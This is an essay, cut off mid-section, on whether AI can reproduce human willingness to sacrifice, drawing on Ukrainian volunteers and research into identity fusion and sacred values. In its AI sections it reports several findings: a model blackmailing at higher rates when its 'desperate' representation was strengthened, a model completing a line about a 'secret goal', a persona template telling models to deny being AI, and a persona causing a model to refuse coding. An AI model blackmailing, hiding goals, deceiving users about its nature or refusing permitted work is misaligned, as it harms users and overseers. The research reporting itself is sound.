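# Whether AI could reproduce human willingness to sacrifice, and why that willingness is hard to model

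## What it would mean for a machine to reproduce human willingness to sacrifice

Sacrifice means giving up one's life, safety, freedom or livelihood for another person, a group or a value. Its military form, will to fight, is the disposition to start fighting and to continue when success looks less likely or losses grow. Psychologists, anthropologists and military analysts study people's willingness to make such sacrifices. Whether an AI system could reproduce that willingness is a newer question, and it is ambiguous because "reproduce" can mean that the system predicts who will make a sacrifice, imitates a person who would, or has a comparable willingness of its own.

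Yaryna Arieva was an unpaid, part-time member of Kyiv's city council when Russia launched its full-scale attack on Ukraine on 24 February 2022. She and her fiancé, Sviatoslav Fursin, had planned to marry in May. They married that day instead, collected weapons and joined the territorial defence force, the volunteer branch of Ukraine's armed forces, as Kottasová reported for CNN a year later in *They got married the day Russia invaded*. They could have left Kyiv, as many people did in the first weeks of the assault, according to Chernikova's account for Voice of America. Arieva told CNN at the time that they might die, but that they meant to "fight for our land" (NDTV, 2022). Fursin jumped onto a bus full of volunteers, unsure where it was going. A commander put him in charge of ten people because he was the only one of the eleven who had ever held an automatic weapon. Arieva worked at the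 unit's base from seven in the morning until ten at night.

An AI system given everything on record about Arieva up to 23 February might have correctly predicted that she would stay. Another might write diary entries that her friends would accept as hers. Neither ability would make a system willing to lose anything for Kyiv, or for whatever a machine might value instead.

### Predicting

A system can forecast an act without resembling the person who performs it. Life insurers, for example, forecast deaths from tables. A formula based on a few survey answers might likewise identify the probable volunteers in a district of Kyiv, yet be unable to produce one sentence in the voice of any of them. Being willing to sacrifice also does not make someone a good forecaster. "In our dreams, when we were imagining it, we were so heroic and strong," Arieva told Kottasová, but the reality was one wash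 a week and too little sleep.

Predictions can be tested by comparing forecasts written down beforehand with what people then did. The forecasts also have to do better than giving the same answer for everyone. If five residents in a hundred take up arms, a forecaster who predicts that nobody will is right 95 times in a hundred but misses every volunteer. A better test is to get a probability for each person, then check whether about 30 per cent of those given a 30 per cent chance joined, and whether the volunteers were given higher probabilities than the rest.

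Even a good forecast of who joins may not predict who stays. A volunteer with the pseudonym Tornado, whom DW interviewed, joined on the first day of the war and served in cold that cracked the skin of his hands. He stayed when seven men in his unit left because they couldn't take it. A forecaster also can't infer a person's next decision from the last one. Euromaidan Press' *My name has been on Russia's kill lists* (2022) describes Maryna, a 23-year-old journalist who had five minutes to pack before fleeing Mariupol, after a warning that Russia had her name on a list. In Kyiv she reproached herself for leaving, decided that reporting was not enough and joined the territorial defence. A forecaster who had classed her as someone who flees would have predicted her departure from Mariupol but, within weeks, would have missed her decision to join up.

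In *What Sustains Wars*, the anthropologist Atran (2025) traces willingness to sacrifice to identity fusion, a felt oneness with a group, and to sacred values, which their holders refuse to trade for money. He also notes that the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in 2022 to misjudging Ukraine's will to fight, so this willingness is hard to judge in nations as well as in individuals.

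### Imitating

Language models are AI systems that imitate well because developers first train them to predict text. Given the start of a document, a model assigns probabilities to what comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, to make the real continuation more probable. This happens over billions or trillions of examples.

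To continue a story well, a model has to keep track of what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model trained only to predict text can continue the story with David's lukewarm reference, which requires some working representation of both people's aims. The same ability lets it write a volunteer's letter home or a deserter's excuses.

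Developers then train the model further to answer and act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others, based on human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. A "reward" here is a signal that changes the model's weights. If developers reward brave-sounding answers, the model will give more of them, but that doesn't show whether it has acquired anything beyond the habit of sounding brave.

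Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compare the language model to an author and the Assistant that answers users to its leading character. Later training mostly refines the character's personality. On this view, the Assistant can have goals, as a fictional character can, without the language model sharing them. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the language model also has goals of its own. One of their demonstrations suggests that a model's stated motive can be poor evidence of its actual goals. They began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a line about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed the line with making paperclips. That goal is common in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training instilled it. A model's statement that it is ready to die for its comrades deserves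 the same suspicion, because the model may be completing a familiar kind of speech.

Users can also choose the character through persona prompting, which means telling a language model to answer as a particular kind of person. The template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) has a blank for the role, followed by instructions to speak from that character's experiences and beliefs, stay in character, and not admit to being an AI even if asked directly. If a user fills the blank with "a Kyiv councillor who has joined the territorial defence", the model will answer in the first person about fear and duty.

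Giving a model a persona mainly changes the style of its answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles and found only small differences in overall quality, though the personas made answers sound more expert and harder to read. Sometimes a persona also changes what a model does in ways nobody requested. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), the persona of a non-programmer led one leading model to hedge and decline to write code, although nothing in the prompt told it to. A comparably capable model from another family showed almost none of this. The finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a simulated volunteer will have traits that come from the model's own assumptions about volunteers, and another model would supply different ones.

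In a fair test of imitation, people who had served in the territorial defence would compare real and generated testimony, unlabelled, and could question the speaker at length. Passing this test would not let anyone predict what Arieva will do next. If one line of the prompt is changed, the same model will produce equally fluent testimony in the voice of one of the seven who left Tornado's unit.

Passing would also not show that the model values anything. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, one as a Ruthless Queen and the other as a bard who longs to follow her wherever she goes. The second player can voice the bard's devotion all evening without sharing it. In their view, the bard has no mind of his own because the two players' minds already explain everything that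 happens in the game. The comparison with a language model is imperfect because a human player keeps a settled identity apart from the role, whereas *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that a model can take on many roles and has no unique character behind them.

### Having the disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to act a certain way in certain conditions, regardless of any feelings. A glass is fragile even while it sits on the shelf. Similarly, if Arieva was willing to risk her life for Kyiv, she was probably already willing on 23 February, before anything required her to act.

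Feeling and disposition usually arrive together in people, so they are easy to confuse. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes fear as narrowing attention, speeding up decisions about threats and readying the body to act. Arieva told Kottasová that the night Fursin left for his first battle was the scariest of her life, and that she prayed to all the gods she knew, though she was not religious. She stayed at the base. Her willingness to stay opposed her fear, so the two must have been separate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) finds the same separation in Aristotle, who treats courage as a lasting readiness to respond well to danger that requires no fixed amount of fear. Two people can perform the same brave act, one against every inclination and the other wholeheartedly.

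Philosophers disagree about whether wanting something involves feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would probably bring it about if one's beliefs were correct. Wider definitions also require a disposition to have certain conscious experiences. A machine that felt nothing could want things on Stalnaker's definition but not on the wider ones, so part of the disagreement over whether machines have desires is about what the word "desire" means, and no experiment will settle that part.

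Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. In a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and the opposite adjustment reduced it to zero. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think that even the phrase "functional emotions" goes too far, because the representations shift the model's output without reorganising its attention, speed and motivation as fear does in a person. Their objection does not rest on the absence of conscious feeling. For the question of sacrifice, the result shows that an internal state can drive behaviour under pressure, even without proof that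 the model feels anything. It does not show that the model has a stable tendency, because the experimenters changed the state themselves.

Stability shows in actions over time, so a chat answer is poor evidence of it, because the model gives up nothing by answering. An AI agent, which is a language model set up to take actions over many steps, offers more to observe. Developers surround the model with software, known as scaffolding, that provides tools such as a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer, and a user states the goal in ordinary language. An agent can spend a budget, delete files or abandon its own task so that another agent can finish. It might reliably abandon its task for another agent but leave only a line in a log, which would not sound like Arieva. It might also be very bad at predicting which residents of Kyiv would stay.

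If the user had told the machine to give way, however, it would only have been following an instruction. A guided missile destroys itself on every successful mission, and nobody calls that a sacrifice. An instruction comes from outside and lapses when it is withdrawn, whereas a person with a motive keeps looking for ways to act on it. Arieva's case shows the difference. In April 2022 the military decided to keep only volunteers with previous experience and asked the couple to leave. "We didn't want to be protected, we wanted to do something," she said. Though both had lost their jobs, they began taking food and supplies to settlements that Ukraine had recovered, sometimes making several trips a day.

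A machine's motive for sacrifice should be judged by whether the underlying value survives changes that ought not to affect it, rather than by its origin. People learn their values from others, as Zare notes, and a machine's could come from training. Zare asks that the value shape perception, planning and action across superficially different versions of a situation, persist when nobody is there to approve, and fit with the system's other commitments. A value that appears only because a prompt contains it fails this test, since the next prompt can replace it. Zare cites an experiment by Kovač and colleagues in which the values that language models expressed across simulated contexts became less stable as conversations lengthened, which is a bad sign for attempts to produce devotion with a persona prompt.

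To reproduce human willingness to sacrifice, a machine would have to give up something its own goals depend on, when it could have chosen to lose less and nobody had told it to accept the loss. It would also have to do this when the experimenter reworded the situation, removed any hint that generosity would earn praise, or made the loss larger. Each variation rules out another explanation for the behavior, such as obedience or following a well-known script, but none shows whether the machine feels anything.

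Some philosophers would describe such an agent without deciding whether its desires are real. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-desires" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and *Fictionalism about Personas* treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates. Keeling and Street go further, arguing that a chatbot's character, unlike the bard, plausibly has actual beliefs and desires if we cannot predict the conversation efficiently without attributing them to it.

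There are two broad positions on whether a machine could be willing to sacrifice. *The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) represents the first, that a machine without a biological nervous system can feel neither pain nor love, has "no skin in the game", and can only simulate devotion. The second is that willingness to sacrifice is a pattern of motivation that training or design could produce in a machine. This view draws support from *AI Wellbeing*, which finds that almost all the theories it examines allow AI agents to have beliefs and desires.

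## Why people risk their lives for comrades and values

How sacrifice works in people helps determine whether it needs a living body or is a pattern of motives that something else could have. The most developed psychological account is the devoted actor framework, which holds that people who are fused with a group and committed to its sacred values are prone to major sacrifices. Atran and his colleagues at Artis International, a research group that studies violent conflict, drew the framework from interviews with militants and then tested it on much larger groups of civilians.

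*Transcultural pathways to the will to fight* (Gómez, Vázquez and Atran, 2023) proposes that people who feel one with a group come to see it as strong in spirit. This leads them to trust the group, and that trust makes them more willing to suffer for it. The same process can start with feeling one with a leader or a value such as freedom.

### Feeling one with a group

Identity fusion is stronger than pride in a group: a fused person feels that a country's fate is their own, while someone can be proud of the country without feeling this. According to *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* (2025), fused people have intense ties to fellow members, feel that self and group reinforce each other, keep the bond for a long time, and feel in control of the group.

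Researchers have three ways of measuring how fused a person is with a group. In the oldest, the respondent picks one of five drawings of a small circle (the self) and a large circle (the group), ranging from fully apart to the small circle inside the large one. In a touchscreen version, the respondent drags the small circle towards the large one, and the program scores the overlap from 0 to 100. The third is a questionnaire of seven statements. *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports that people who choose complete overlap think and behave differently from people who choose anything less, so "fused" usually means complete overlap.

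*Fusing concept to theory* (2025) describes two main routes to fusion. One is believing that group members share biology. Identical twins tend to be more fused with each other than fraternal twins are, and more willing to die for each other, as expected from kin selection (the spread of traits that help relatives). The belief has a similar effect among strangers. When experimenters prompted people to think about traits they shared with their group, those people felt more like kin to its members and became more willing to fight or die for the group. The other route is going through something life-changing together, as soldiers do.

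Identity fusion can fade. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) defines fusion as producing an "almost irreversible" sense of responsibility, but its title includes the qualification "not forever". Atran reports a study in 35 Spanish prisons that compared prisoners' fusion at sentencing with their fusion at the time of the study, an average of 56 months later. Convicted jihadists were as fused with their group as before, whereas members of violent Latino gangs had become less fused with theirs.

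### Refusing to sell

Devoted actors are also committed to a sacred value, which can be religious or secular. Researchers test whether a value is sacred by offering something in exchange for it. In one procedure that Atran describes, believers were offered real money to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on a piece of paper and then burn it. People who hold a value sacred turn such offers down. They also resist pressure from family and peers, ignore ways out of their commitment, and care about the value just as much when it is distant in time or place.

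Earlier laboratory work had raised doubts about whether any values are sacred in this sense. American students said they would never compromise certain values, then did so once the benefit was large enough, which led some psychologists to call the values "pseudosacred". But those students had little at stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied people directly affected by the Israeli-Palestinian conflict: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises on offer, and some ruled out compromise no matter how much their people gained. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and over 80 per cent of the refugees.

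Each person read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one of the experiments with refugees, the basic version had Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel, and the outcome was two states. The second version added a billion dollars a year for a hundred years from the United States and the European Union. The third offered no money, but Israel would give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank. Settlers and students read deals adapted to their own claims.

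Adding the material benefit made absolutists angrier and increased their support for violent opposition. Settlers and students who disliked the compromise but did not hold the issue sacred became less hostile, as people would in ordinary bargaining. Participants were randomly assigned to see the deal with or without the benefit, so the benefit must have caused these changes. But absolutists may also have differed from the others in ways the experiment did not randomize, such as a deeper distrust of the other side, and this could explain why the two groups reacted in opposite ways.

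Symbolic concessions calmed absolutists, even when they changed nothing in practice. One of the deals offered to settlers already stipulated that Israel would take in no refugees, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return was purely symbolic. Yet concessions of this kind cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters. Among refugees, an Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Neither side thought the concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so they were not just responding to better prospects of success.

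People will therefore weigh one sacred value against another, so neither has infinite weight, but they refuse to trade either for something that isn't sacred. This is a problem for any model that measures every outcome on a single scale. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* (2021) found that information about losses could change attitudes among non-religious Israelis. This finding fits the same pattern, because the threatened loss that moved them was that of their democracy, which is also a value.

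People could also refuse money just to impress the interviewer. For *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019), Hamid, Pretus and colleagues looked for a difference that would be hard to fake by scanning the brains of 30 men from Barcelona's Pakistani community who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In the scanner, each man answered 80 differently worded questions, rating from 1 to 7 how willing he was to fight and die for six values he held sacred and six he did not. Ratings averaged 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others, and the men answered faster on the sacred ones. When rating sacred values, they also showed less activity in frontal and parietal regions that earlier research had linked to weighing costs and consequences.

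This fits the idea that the men were not calculating, but it doesn't establish it. Those regions have other functions, and Hamid and colleagues suggest that a sacred value may act as a ready-made answer that takes less effort. A man who did his calculating years ago and remembers the result would also answer quickly. The brain findings are also inconsistent. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, asked 38 young Moroccan men in Barcelona nearly the same question and found more activity for sacred values in the left inferior frontal gyrus, where Hamid's team had found less.

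People's willingness to die for a value, or at least their stated willingness, seems easier to change than the value itself. Both teams shifted the ratings in a single session. Hamid and colleagues showed the men made-up averages for "the Pakistani community in Barcelona" that were two points below their own answers, and their stated willingness to fight and die fell for both sacred and ordinary values. Six months later, the 18 men the team could still reach classed almost all of their values as they had before. Pretus and colleagues had their participants play an online ball game with three supposed Spaniards, who threw the ball to half of the men only twice in thirty throws. These excluded men became more willing to fight and die for values they had not held sacred.

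### Strength of spirit and trust

Atran's team found the next part of the explanation by accident. In early 2015, they were asking captured ISIS fighters and fighters from the PKK, a secular Kurdish Marxist movement, to rate how formidable various forces were. They gave the fighters a tablet showing two male bodies with flags over their heads, and a slider that made each body bigger and more muscular. According to Atran, fighters on both sides threw down the tablets and said that only spiritual strength mattered, by which they meant courage and how firmly a group believes in its cause.

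The researchers kept the body images and the slider but began asking for two ratings: physical formidability, which covers manpower and firepower, and spiritual formidability, which is the strength of a group's conviction and character. Combatants in northern Iraq rated the United States high physically and low spiritually, and ISIS the reverse. When Gómez and Atran asked Spaniards what they had meant by their spiritual ratings, 59 per cent mentioned convictions and 58 per cent inner strength such as heart or willpower. Some of the link between spiritual formidability and sacrifice may therefore come from asking similar questions twice, because saying that a group has great willpower is close to saying that its members will suffer for it.

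Fighters also talked about trust in the interviews. A Peshmerga, a fighter for Iraq's Kurdish regional government, told the researchers that he trusted Kurdistan but not Iraq, whose army had run from ISIS. An ISIS fighter said he would stop trusting his fellow holy warriors if they compromised on Islamic law. Gómez and colleagues measure trust with one to four questions, depending on the study. Among 120 US Air Force cadets, fusion with fellow cadets was associated with trust in cadets and officers, while fusion with friends outside the service was associated with trust in those friends. The link between fusion and trust therefore depends on the group and does not just reflect a generally trusting personality.

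To measure willingness to sacrifice, researchers typically ask respondents whether they would lose their job, go to jail, use violence, die, or let their children suffer physical punishment.

### Thirty-one studies

Gómez and colleagues used these measures with nearly 12,000 people in nine countries. They examined the links separately in fourteen studies, and in seventeen they examined the whole chain or used it to predict behaviour. The respondents included prisoners, refugees, people in Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, and Ukrainians before and after the 2022 invasion.

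Most of the analyses estimate an indirect effect. If one more unit of fusion goes with *a* more units of spiritual formidability, each unit of spiritual formidability goes with *d* more units of trust, and each unit of trust goes with *b* more units of willingness, then the indirect effect is *a* × *d* × *b*. With only one intermediate step, it is the product of two slopes.

In interviews with 122 prisoners implicated in jihadist terrorism, the indirect effect of fusion on sacrifice for the group was 0.12 through spiritual formidability and 0.05 through physical formidability. For 152 members of Latino gangs, the figures were 0.10 and 0.03. In a survey of 1,910 Spaniards about democracy, the effect through the full chain was 0.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.31). These effects are modest, but Gómez and colleagues count 17 replications in seven countries.

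Multiplying slopes does not reveal which way the causes run. Respondents answered every question in one sitting, and someone already determined to fight for Ukraine might for that reason rate it as strong and trustworthy. Two of the 31 studies were experiments that could separate cause from correlation, and both took place online in Spain:

- The researchers told 476 people about an invented survey in which most Spaniards considered their country spiritually strong, or in which most considered it weak. Those who read "strong" rated Spain as stronger in spirit and said they would sacrifice more. The manipulation accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in perceived strength and 5 per cent of the variation in sacrifice. With no neutral group, it is unclear whether the good news raised willingness or the bad news lowered it.
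- In the other experiment, with 611 people, some read that 78.3 per cent of Spaniards had high confidence in their country and the rest read about electric cars. The first group's average willingness to sacrifice was 1.08, against 0.74 for the others. The manipulation accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in both trust and willingness.

There is therefore some causal evidence for the later links, though it comes from comfortable civilians answering hypothetical questions. The researchers did not vary fusion in either experiment, so the evidence for the start of the chain and the order of its steps comes from correlations and from separate work such as the shared-traits experiments.

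Of this research, the Ukrainian surveys come closest to Yaryna Arieva's position. Gómez and colleagues questioned 479 Ukrainians shortly before the invasion, 574 during Russia's first offensive and 426 eight months later, and found the same chain each time. But each survey covered only one point in time, so they can't show whether the people with high scores before the invasion were the ones who later took up arms. In their only study of actions, the researchers asked 717 Spaniards what they had done for Ukraine. About 48 per cent reported doing something, usually giving money or food or helping a charity, and 2.2 per cent had taken in a refugee. The chain predicted who reported helping, but donating food is far less dangerous than fighting.

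### Fighters who put the value first

To study people closer to combat, Gómez and Atran's team went to northern Iraq in February and March 2016 and interviewed 56 men who had fought ISIS at the village of Kudilah. About ninety ISIS fighters had held off several hundred opponents there, and more than half of the ninety died. The interviewees were 19 Peshmerga, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen.

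Each man saw three overlapping circles on a tablet, standing for himself, his group and his sacred value. The group and value circles then moved to opposite sides, and he had to drag his own circle to one of them. Where possible, the researchers set his two most important groups against his two most important values. Among the fighters, 86 per cent chose a value over a group at least once, and 59 per cent chose a value over their family. In a Spanish sample, more than 77 per cent chose family over the value. In both countries, people who chose the value said they would make more sacrifices for it.

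The 86 per cent includes every fighter who chose his value over a group at least once. A fighter could face as many as four such choices, and he still counted if he sided with his people in all the others. The groups also varied, from family and close friends to the Iraqi people or all Muslims, so the figure doesn't only measure choices between cause and comrades. That choice is clearer in Atran's interviews with ISIS and PKK fighters, who were ready to abandon comrades they thought willing to compromise, but Gómez and Atran had too few of these men for statistical analysis.

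The sacrifice score also mixes self-sacrifice with readiness to commit atrocities. It counted how many of five things a man would do for his value: die, let his family suffer, carry out a suicide attack, kill civilians, and torture women and children. The last two harm other people rather than the man himself. Peshmerga averaged 2.6, Iraqi army Kurds 1.8 and Sunni militiamen 1.7.

The men's battle wounds are one check on whether they meant what they said. Twenty-nine of the 56 had been wounded, and they expressed more willingness to sacrifice than the others. This is better evidence than an online survey can provide. Still, whether a man is wounded depends partly on luck and on where his commander posts him, and suffering for a cause may itself deepen his attachment to it.

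The more a fighter rated his own side above ISIS in spirit, the more he said he would sacrifice. The equivalent gap in physical strength did not reliably predict his willingness to sacrifice. Together, the two gaps accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in that willingness. But with 56 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of physical strength. The sample also consists of survivors. The team had hoped to interview twenty men from each force but fell short, partly because some were killed or wounded first.

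### The same process with different values

The Iraqi fighters risked their lives on the same side of the front but held different values sacred. For 63 per cent of the Peshmerga it was "Kurdeity", a sense of Kurdish language, heritage and land, while Kurds in the Iraqi army more often named an independent Kurdistan. The Sunni Arabs mostly chose the integrity of Iraq, which an independent Kurdistan would break up.

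Atran brings together surveys in which the sacred value was democracy or religious law. In each, people who were both fused with their group and committed to the value expressed the most willingness to sacrifice.

| Population | Fused with | Sacred value | Share who were devoted actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moroccan neighbourhoods, 2014 | A family-like group of comrades | Strict Islamic law | About a third |
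| Gaza, 2025 | Palestine | Islamic law as the law of the land | About a fifth |
| Spain, 2014 | Spain | Democracy | 12 per cent |
| Taiwan, 2025 | Taiwan | Democracy | 49 per cent |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the societies by courage, partly because the samples differed. The Taiwanese sample was 613 people likely to have a role in resisting an invasion, such as reservists and first responders, whereas the Gaza sample was representative. Threat also affects how people answer. The Spaniards showed the pattern only after being reminded of terrorist attacks, and even then the devoted actors among them stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

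Culture shapes which groups and values people will risk their lives for, through stories, rituals, shared hardship and leaders they believe. Governments can change those values, and Atran gives the Soviet Union in 1941 as an example. As German forces advanced, Stalin called on people to fight for the motherland instead of communism and stopped the campaign against the Orthodox Church. He brought communist ideals back once the war had turned. Values can also outlast the organisation that promoted them. In camps for displaced Iraqis after the fall of Mosul, Atran's team met Sunni Arabs who had come to see ISIS as brutal and corrupt but still wanted Islamic law under a caliphate. Fusion and sacred values don't require violence, and Atran suggests they may have served leaders such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

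### Comrades, pay and punishment

An older explanation is that soldiers fight for the few people beside them. Studies of the German army in the Second World War attributed soldiers' will to fight to their ties to the squad and platoon, and Whitehouse and colleagues found that fusion with close comrades was a main determinant of will to fight among Libyan insurgents in 2011. This may be partly self-interested. The sociologist Charles Moskos observed that a soldier's survival in ground combat depends on support from others, which he gets largely by supporting them.

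Gómez and Atran reply that the Libyan study included no questions about values, so it could not have found that they mattered more. That is a fair point, but their own evidence that values can come first rests on the small Iraqi sample. Atran also concluded from earlier case studies of suicide terrorism, in work he quotes in his 2025 review, that people almost never kill and die for a cause alone, but for each other. The two explanations may describe one process. *Spiritual over physical formidability determines willingness to fight and sacrifice through loyalty* (2022) proposes that people who feel spiritually strong become willing to fight because they are loyal to their group, and notes that armies deliberately cultivate such loyalty.

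Coercion and pay are harder to rule out as explanations, because the chain includes neither and the Iraqi study did not compare them with values. Atran's argument against them is that, since 1945, insurgents have prevailed with a quarter to a tenth of the resources of armies and police that rely mainly on pay, promotion and punishment. But insurgents also differ from state forces in their knowledge of the terrain, their foreign backing and what they would lose if defeated. Atran accepts that Stalin's authoritarian control helped mobilise the Soviet military, but credits mass resistance to devotion to the motherland. Historians cannot test how many people would have resisted in 1941 without the secret police.

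Coercion can also hide willingness. *Political repression motivates anti-government violence* (2023) found that repression increases people's motivation for violence against the state, even as jailing activists makes it harder to organise. A quiet population may therefore be willing to fight but lack the means. Other people overestimate their willingness, telling an interviewer that they would die for democracy and then discovering under fire that they would not.

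In his 2025 review, Atran presents the framework as a supplement to accounts based on power and material interest. He distinguishes it from Jasen Castillo's cohesion theory, which adds national ideology and military institutions to the bonds within a unit. Atran argues that devoted actors will make extreme sacrifices even without institutional support or any prospect that their group will survive. He concedes that few conflicts reach that level, but says that fusion and sacred values may be present less visibly in milder ones. Gómez and colleagues point out other omissions, including how social media mobilise people and how social ties across enemy lines can bring down a whole side when its outside support wanes.

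Atran also describes what prevents devotion. American soldiers in Vietnam served fixed tours, and many focused on surviving until their return date. Their opponents had no such date and had been fighting for national liberation since the Japanese occupation. The contrast is plausible, but Atran drew it knowing who won. A stricter test would measure fusion, values and trust in two armies before they fought.

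The framework covers soldiers, insurgents and their active supporters, and Atran says it does not directly model the strategic decisions of leaders. Yet one of his main examples is the British War Cabinet's decision not to negotiate with Germany at the end of May 1940, when the evacuation from Dunkirk was unfinished and Lord Halifax and others favoured talks. A survey of the British public might have shown how many people would fight on, but not what a few ministers would decide.

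## How sacrifice for kin and group evolves, in people and in robots

Identity fusion and sacred values help explain why particular people sacrifice themselves, but not how the willingness to do so evolved. Natural selection spreads inherited traits whose carriers leave more descendants, and someone who dies young for others usually leaves fewer. Biologists have a standard explanation for sacrifices that benefit relatives, but they disagree about sacrifices for comrades.

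### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the standard explanation in 1964. Suppose a gene variant makes its carriers help those around them. Helping costs each carrier *c* offspring, and an individual surrounded entirely by carriers gains *b* offspring from their help. Carriers receive more help than non-carriers if the variant is more common among their neighbours. Relatedness, *r*, is the size of that difference: the share of carriers among a carrier's neighbours minus the share among a non-carrier's neighbours. On average, then, a carrier gains *rb* more offspring than a non-carrier from help received, and loses *c* by giving help. The variant spreads when

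*rb* > *c*

For full siblings, *r* is 0.5. If the variant is rare, a carrier's sister has an even chance of having inherited it from the same parent, while a non-carrier's sister almost certainly lacks it. As the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Thou Art Godshatter*, relatedness depends only on the genes that vary within a reproducing population, not on overall similarity such as the 95 per cent of genes that people share with chimpanzees.

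If a woman dies to save three full siblings from certain death, and all four could have expected the same number of future children, selection favours the act. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so the three lives saved count as 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one life lost. Saving two siblings would exactly balance her death, and selection would work against dying for only one. First cousins have a relatedness of 0.125, so she would have to save more than eight of them. Unrelated comrades have a relatedness of 0, so the total is zero however many she saves.

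Most sacrifices risk death rather than guarantee it, which makes Hamilton's rule easier to satisfy. A one-in-ten risk of death counts as a loss of 0.1 lives, while pulling a sibling from a river counts as a gain of 0.5, because siblings have a relatedness of 0.5. The rescue therefore easily satisfies the rule. Taking even that small risk for an unrelated comrade does not, because the relatedness is zero.

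Hamilton's rule is hard to test in the wild because biologists can seldom measure how many offspring a helper gives up and how many more its relatives raise as a result. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) used long-term records of a small bird that sometimes helps to raise other birds' chicks. They found that helpers were less likely to survive, so helping was a sacrifice.

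The rule also doesn't specify why carriers end up near each other. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) notes that in its most general form the rule covers every case of natural selection, including those where *r* is positive for reasons other than family ties. A willingness to die for comrades could therefore spread if something other than kinship directed its benefits towards people who shared it.

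### Reputation and punishment

A man can benefit from fighting bravely because a reputation for courage may help him find allies and a wife, and he may lose both if he runs. Reputation matters most where nobody can order anyone to fight. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (2025) describes how small-scale societies without formal armies rely on adolescent and adult males volunteering in large numbers.

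Punishment instead works by harming those who refuse to fight. Suppose that fighting carries a one-in-five chance of death, and that the group drives out men who refuse, which reduces their expected offspring by 30 per cent. A man then has more expected offspring if he fights, even among complete strangers. But a man who fights for this reason is choosing the smaller loss, which is hard to call a sacrifice. The explanation also doesn't easily extend to certain death, because the dead gain nothing from a good reputation. Their children might benefit from it, but that benefit would work through kin selection.

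Punishing people also requires sacrifice, so it needs explaining too. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people paid to punish someone for treating another person ungenerously. When the victim belonged to their own language group, they punished outsiders more severely than fellow members. Participants also gave away money, with each recipient gaining exactly what the giver lost. Kin selection can't favour such gifts even between identical twins, because Hamilton's rule requires *rb* to be greater than *c*, and here *r* is 1 and *b* equals *c*.

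Comrades in small groups are often distant relatives. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* describes a model by Lehmann and Feldman in which adolescent males' fighting harms them but wins resources or mates for their groupmates. Kin selection can favour their bravery even in large groups, where average relatedness (Hamilton's *r*) is low, if the benefit (*b*) is large enough.

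### A simulation of altruism and war

Choi and Bowles proposed that war could make self-sacrifice spread without close kinship. In their simulation, each person is either altruistic (willing to sacrifice for their own group) or not, and either parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists, who have both traits, fight.

In peacetime, selection within the group works against both altruism and parochialism. An altruist gives up 0.01 units of reproductive payoff to produce a common good worth 0.02, which all 26 adults in the group share equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. Parochial people miss out on the benefits that tolerant people get from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups.

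Twenty such groups meet in pairs once per generation. The chance of a hostile meeting is one minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares. If both groups are 80 per cent tolerant, the chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 per cent. Hostility leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid a damaging battle. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, the weaker group also loses a fraction of its remaining members equal to two and a half times that difference in shares. If the difference is 20 percentage points, half of the weaker group's survivors die. The winners' children then settle the emptied places.

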